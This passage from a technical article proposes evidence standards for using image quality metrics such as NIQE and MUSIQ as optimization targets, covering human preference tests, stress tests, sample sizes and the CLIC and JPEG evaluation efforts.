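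The strength of the optimization could also change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues used one value of λ and at most 40 steps for every metric. They put the metrics on a common scale by passing each one's scores through an S-shaped curve fitted to the ratings in LIVE. These curves flatten at both ends, so metrics can differ in how strongly they change an image even when λ is the same. Repeating the comparison at several values of λ would show whether CLIPIQA+ came sixth because it is a poor optimization target or because its effect on the images was too weak.

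## Requirements for a metric that will be optimized

A metric can be accurate enough to compare finished systems but too easy to exploit in training, so the evidence it needs depends on how heavily it will be optimized. The table lists proposed requirements for each level of optimization pressure. Each row adds to the requirements in the rows above it.

| Use of the metric | Evidence needed first |
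|---|---|
| Comparing finished systems that nobody has tuned to the metric | Agreement with people on those systems' images, including the best ones |
| Choosing among a few outputs or settings | The same agreement, measured on the generator in question, and a check that the chosen outputs preserve content |
| Searching thousands of outputs, or ranking a contest | Correct response to known ways of inflating a score, human preference for the optimized images, human ratings at several levels of pressure, and held-out judges |
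| Training a generator or following the metric's gradient | Stability under small changes, and all the human tests repeated on images from that training method |

A metric meets these requirements only for a specified generator, optimization method and amount of optimization, such as choosing the best of 100 images from a particular model.

Two of these requirements come from published work. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, write that testing metrics for image compression requires many kinds of artifacts and finely spaced differences, particularly among high-quality images. Antsiferova and colleagues write that benchmarks must add tests of robustness. Stress tests, comparisons of optimized images, content checks and held-out judges are existing practices, made here into conditions for optimizing a metric. The requirement for human ratings at several levels of optimization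 pressure is inferred from the over-optimization curves of language models. The grading is also an inference, as is extending the first requirement from compression to other generators.

### Agreement with people, including on the best images

A metric can correlate strongly with human ratings overall and still misjudge one kind of generator. Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, found this with JPEG AI, a compression standard that uses neural networks. They compared 15 full-reference metrics with people's judgments of 300 images, made by compressing five photographs with JPEG AI and five older programs. The table gives rank correlations for some of the metrics.

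| Metric | All six programs | JPEG AI only |
|---|---|---|
| CVVDP | 0.961 | 0.843 |
| HDR-VDP-2 | 0.929 | 0.814 |
| VMAF NEG | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| SSIM | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.816 | 0.815 |

CVVDP was the best metric overall but only average on JPEG AI. Most of the metrics overrated JPEG AI's images compared with those from older programs. A correlation calculated only on JPEG AI's images can't reveal this, because overrating them all by the same amount doesn't change their order. Training a model to optimize such a metric could favor artifacts that the metric doesn't penalize.

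Researchers should therefore report the rank correlation for each generator, the same correlation among the images people rated highest, and how much the metric overrates each generator on average. To find the overrating, they can use all the images to fit one curve that predicts ratings from the metric's scores. If people rate two generators' images 4.0 on average, but the curve predicts 4.3 for the first and 4.0 for the second, the metric overrates the first by 0.3 points.

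Metrics need separate testing on the best images because existing ones tend to level off at high quality, according to *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025). The AIC2026 dataset has suitable images for this. Jenadeleh and colleagues chose 70 of 2,787 candidate pictures, partly because metrics disagreed about them. They compressed each picture with seven of 17 program configurations at 20 levels of damage, which produced 9,618 usable images. The levels are about 0.2 just noticeable differences apart. A viewer has a 50% chance of detecting damage of one just noticeable difference.

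The 36 metrics tested disagreed more as the differences became smaller, and most on images from programs that use neural networks. Some of the metrics must be wrong, but there were no human ratings to show which. The researchers also spaced the levels using CVVDP, which had overrated JPEG AI's images in the 2025 study, so the steps between levels may not look equal to viewers.

This requirement takes the most effort to meet if researchers want to measure very small differences. The 2025 study collected 96,200 responses from 459 people to score 50 JPEG AI images, or nearly 2,000 per image. It also found no statistically significant difference between two metrics' correlations of 0.903 and 0.921. The uncertainty is probably larger than the significance test implied, because the test treated the 300 images as independent although they came from only five photographs.

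### Known ways of inflating a score

The second requirement is that the metric not reward noise, sharpening halos, excessive contrast or excessive saturation. To test this, a researcher can increase each effect in good photographs in small steps, ask viewers which version looks best, and check whether the metric's score peaks at about the same strength. Checking only that the score falls as the effect gets stronger isn't enough, because viewers like some sharpening. If viewers prefer a sharpening strength of 20% and the score keeps rising until 60%, an optimizer will produce halos.

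The changes should go in both directions, such as raising and lowering contrast. *Perceptual impact of the loss function on deep-learning image coding performance* (Mohammadi and Ascenso, 2023) trained a compression network on nine full-reference metrics in turn. Training on two of them, NLPD and GMSD, shifted colors and made contrast too low, which a test of excessive contrast alone would miss.

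Researchers have stress-tested metrics in a similar way since at least 2011. Antsiferova and colleagues describe early work by Ciaramello and Reibman that searched for three kinds of error:

- a false ordering, where the metric prefers the image that people like less
- a false difference, where the metric separates images that people consider equal
- a false tie, where the metric scores two images equally although people prefer one.

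A metric does the most harm in optimization when it ranks a worse image above a better one, because it then pushes the generator toward worse images. The main measure to report is therefore how often the metric scores a visibly overdone version of a photograph above the version viewers liked best. This test takes little work, since the same altered photographs and viewers' choices can be reused for every metric.

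### Human preference for the optimized images

To check whether a higher score means a better picture, a researcher shows people pairs of images, one made with the optimization and one without, in random order and without labels. The researcher then reports the share of choices that favor the optimized image, with a confidence interval.

If people have no preference, that share should be about 50%. The number of independent judgments needed to detect a true preference p is

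n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists (its power). For a preference of 60%, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.1², or about 194 judgments. The result would be statistically significant if at least 111 of the 194 favored the optimized image.

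| True preference for the optimized image | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

The judgments must be independent, but in many studies they are not, because several people judge the same photograph. If m people judge each photograph and their answers have a correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judgments is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. For example, if 25 people judge the same ten photographs and r is 0.2, their 250 judgments are equivalent to 250 / 5.8, or about 43, independent ones. Using more photographs with fewer judgments of each is therefore better than adding viewers.

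Zhang and colleagues found preferences of 77% to 88% for images optimized with MS-LIQE, which are large enough to be convincing even with this correction. With only ten photographs per task, a 60% preference would not have been convincing. They chose photographs that the optimization had changed a lot. This is a good way to look for damage, but estimating the average benefit requires a random sample.

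The test also needs a control, because a diffusion model or longer training may improve the images regardless of the metric. The unoptimized images should go through the same process without the metric.

### Human ratings at several levels of pressure

One comparison can't show whether people's preference is still rising or has begun to fall. To find out, a developer can save images at several levels of optimization, such as different numbers of training steps or values of λ, and have people compare each level with the unoptimized images. The measure to report is the highest level up to which preference rises with the score. None of the image studies discussed earlier measured this with human ratings.

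Five levels at 194 judgments each would take 970 judgments, which is enough to detect serious damage but not to find the exact peak. Suppose people prefer moderately optimized images to the unoptimized ones 66% of the time, and heavily optimized images to the unoptimized ones 70% of the time. Under the usual model for converting choices into scores, they would prefer the heavily optimized images to the moderately optimized ones only about 54.5% of the time. Confirming that difference alone would take about 970 judgments. When two levels are this hard to tell apart, the lower one is safer because the metric's errors have less effect on the generator.

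### Stability, content and held-out judges

Stability tests look for changes that viewers can't see but that raise the score. They need many gradient steps. In tests by Antsiferova and colleagues, one step lowered HyperIQA's scores, but ten steps raised them more than they raised the scores of ten of the 14 other metrics. Tests should also include a search that uses only the scores, because gradient steps may fail just because the metric's gradient is hard to follow. Researchers should report the rise as a share of the metric's normal range, alongside the metric's agreement with human judgments.

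These tests need computing time but no viewers. The whole comparison took about 2,000 GPU hours, or roughly 15 for each combination of metric and attack. A poor result doesn't always rule a metric out, since UNIQUE did poorly in these tests but placed third in the diffusion comparison.

The objective as a whole must preserve content, because a no-reference metric can't detect whether a face or a street sign has changed. *Fidelity-preserving Learning-Based Image Compression* (2024) warns that some common rating methods may also be unreliable for detecting such changes because they measure appeal. Viewers should therefore see the input beside the output and answer a separate question about what has changed.

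Software can help by reading text and comparing faces, which makes it practical to check many outputs. Evaluators should report the share of outputs with changed content before and after optimization. If a check of 300 outputs finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/300. For images generated from a text prompt, the check is whether the image still matches the prompt.

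Held-out metrics guard against gains that exist only on the target metric. Zhang and colleagues scored images optimized for MS-LIQE with MANIQA, Q-Align and VisualQuality-R1, which differ substantially in design and training data. All three scores rose in each of 16 combinations of task and starting program, and viewers preferred the optimized images in the four combinations they judged. However, MANIQA usually scored images with artifacts above clean ones in the text-to-image test described earlier, so metrics can't replace human judges.

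Developers should report the change in each held-out score along with the viewers' preference. They also need to repeat the tests whenever the generator, training method or metric changes.

### Applying the standard to NIQE and MUSIQ

The table applies the list to NIQE and to the learned metric MUSIQ, using results from earlier sections.

| Requirement | NIQE | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on generators' images | Poor: 52% to 56% correct on pairs of super-resolved images | Good: 75% to 83% on pairs from the same collection |
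| Agreement among the best images | Mixed: tracked ratings of the better PIRM entries, but nearly reversed the order of four GANs in PIPAL | Untested |
| Response to noise, halos, contrast and saturation | Ignores color and most contrast changes; otherwise untested against viewers' preferences | A contest team raised the score with blending, sharpening, contrast and saturation; untested against viewers' preferences |
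| Human preference for optimized images | Poor: last of eight metrics, and probably worse than no optimization | Good in one test: 70% preferred the SwinIR model trained with it |
| Human ratings at several levels of pressure | Untested | Untested |
| Stability under small changes | Untested | No direct test, but unrestricted training produced stripes and colored pixels |
| Preservation of content | Needs a separate check | Needs a separate check: mangled letters scored 75, against 49 for the original |
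| Held-out judges and renewed testing | Viewers judged its results with one diffusion model | Viewers judged its results with a diffusion model and SwinIR; NIMA and Q-Align scores also rose |

This evidence doesn't support using NIQE to optimize super-resolved images in any way. NIQE may help compare systems by their average scores when the differences are large, as they were at PIRM. Zhu and Milanfar's success with a different hand-built metric shows that NIQE could still be useful for choosing a setting in some narrow task, but that use would need its own test.

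The evidence supports using MUSIQ to choose among super-resolved images, with a check on text. It also supports using MUSIQ to train SwinIR with a small correction to the network's weights, at the one strength viewers judged. It doesn't support training without such limits. Even in the diffusion comparison, where MUSIQ came second, Zhang and colleagues saw that optimizing for it added unnaturally large hairs along an animal's tail.

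### The CLIC contest and JPEG's work

The Challenge on Learned Image Compression (CLIC), which began in 2018, already tests metrics on the output of competing systems. *Learned Image Compression and Perceptual Metric Challenge* (Versari, Cutler and Johnston, 2022) describes that year's procedure. Teams submitted compression programs and could not change them after the test photographs became public. People then chose between the resulting images, and the organizers used these choices to score metrics submitted in a separate track.

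To keep out careless answers, the organizers required viewers to switch between the two images at least three times before answering. One question in ten included an exact copy of the original, and the organizers discarded any session in which the viewer got fewer than 80% of these questions right. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) used CLIC's comparison method to test a new compression program in a study run by an outside company.

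The best entries in the contest's video track were difficult to rank. VMAF had a rank correlation of 0.86 with viewers' ratings, MS-SSIM 0.79 and PSNR 0.67. The organizers called these correlations insufficient for ranking programs that use machine learning. But viewers could not separate the best entries either. At the higher data rate, the top three had average ratings of 4.45, 4.43 and 4.41, each with a margin of error of 0.05. A test of how well a metric agrees with viewers on the best images should therefore count only the pairs that people can tell apart.

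CLIC also renews its test material. In *Perceptual track submissions open*, Ballé (2024) announced metric tests built from that year's human evaluations, with choices between two images for the image track and average ratings for video. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the best video metric in 2024 reached a rank correlation of 0.825 and adds that metrics used as training losses need to be more robust. By contrast, *NTIRE 2022 Challenge on Perceptual Image Quality Assessment* (2022) describes a no-reference track that used the existing PIPAL dataset.

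CLIC tests whether metrics agree with people and renews those tests, but it doesn't test whether metrics still agree with people after programs have been optimized for them. The compression programs are finished before their outputs are used to test new metrics, so they can't have exploited those metrics. The organizers could test for this by having teams train programs on the previous year's winning metric and asking viewers to judge the results.

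The JPEG committee, which develops the JPEG image formats, is preparing AIC-4, a standard for image quality metrics. JPEG's *Final Call for Proposals for Objective Image Quality Assessment (AIC-4)* (2025) invited researchers to submit metrics by September 2025. The committee received four proposals and prepared a large online viewing experiment to evaluate them, according to *About Antonio Pinheiro* (Pinheiro, 2026), a page of reports on the committee's meetings. The committee has also finished AIC-3, a method for measuring small visible differences, which JPEG lists as published in 2026.

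Jenadeleh and colleagues want to measure such small differences partly because metrics are used as training losses. But the planned experiment uses images from existing compression programs, so it tests how well the metrics predict ratings, not what happens when someone uses them to train a model. VQEG has a similar project for AI-generated content, which SIGMM Records' *VQEG Column* (2025) describes as an effort to standardize viewing tests and metrics.

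Metrics chosen for evaluation can be poor training targets. The *Assessment Criteria* for JPEG AI, an earlier JPEG project, names five metrics for judging compression programs, chosen because they correlate well with human ratings, and adds a controlled viewing test. One of the five, NLPD, shifted colors when Mohammadi and Ascenso trained on it. Another is a version of VIF, a metric they dropped after early trials because training on it and some others worked poorly or was unstable. Both may still be useful for comparing finished programs.

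### Objections to the standard

A basic human preference test is inexpensive. In CLIC's 2022 video study, online workers earned $1 for a task with ten ratings and two checks. At that rate, 194 judgments would cost about $20, and running the test at five levels of optimization pressure would cost about $100, excluding fees and staff time.

Unreliable answers raise the cost of human judgment. In the 2025 study of JPEG AI, screening initially flagged 51 of 98 batches of ordinary comparisons, but only 46 of 600 batches in which software had exaggerated the differences. Experts also cost more than online workers. These costs are a good reason to avoid measuring tiny differences, but they don't justify skipping human judgment. A developer can start with the cheap tests and drop a metric that rewards halos before paying any viewers.

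A metric that works with one generator may fail with another, and its results with a single generator can vary from picture to picture. When Mohammadi and Ascenso trained their network to produce medium-sized files, 120 online viewers generally preferred the results of training on MS-SSIM for five of six pictures. For the smallest files, training on MS-SSIM gave one woman's face an unnatural color, and that version won only 8% of the votes among nine metrics.

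The standard applies to only one combination of metric, generator and method, but some results should carry over to others. If a metric gives high scores to pictures with halos, optimizing for it may add halos to the output of any generator that can produce them, so a failure in one setup is a warning for others. A pass shows only that optimizing one generator did not expose a serious error in the metric.

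A fixed metric probably can't meet these requirements, because an optimizer with enough freedom will find images that the metric overrates. If so, restrictions on the generator and fresh human judgments matter more than the choice of metric. In the experiments with MUSIQ, restricting the training made a large difference, which supports part of this view.

The choice of metric still matters when the restrictions are the same, since LIQE and NIQE gave widely different results in the diffusion comparison. But the objection does rule out approving a metric for unlimited optimization, so the standard requires a stated limit.

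A developer could enforce that limit during training by pausing ten times to have people compare the current images with the unoptimized ones. If the tests are independent, ten tests with a 5% false-alarm rate have up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so each test should use a stricter rate of 0.5%. Detecting a 60% preference then takes about 330 judgments per test, or 3,300 in all. Paying viewers for these judgments would cost about $330 at CLIC's 2022 rate.
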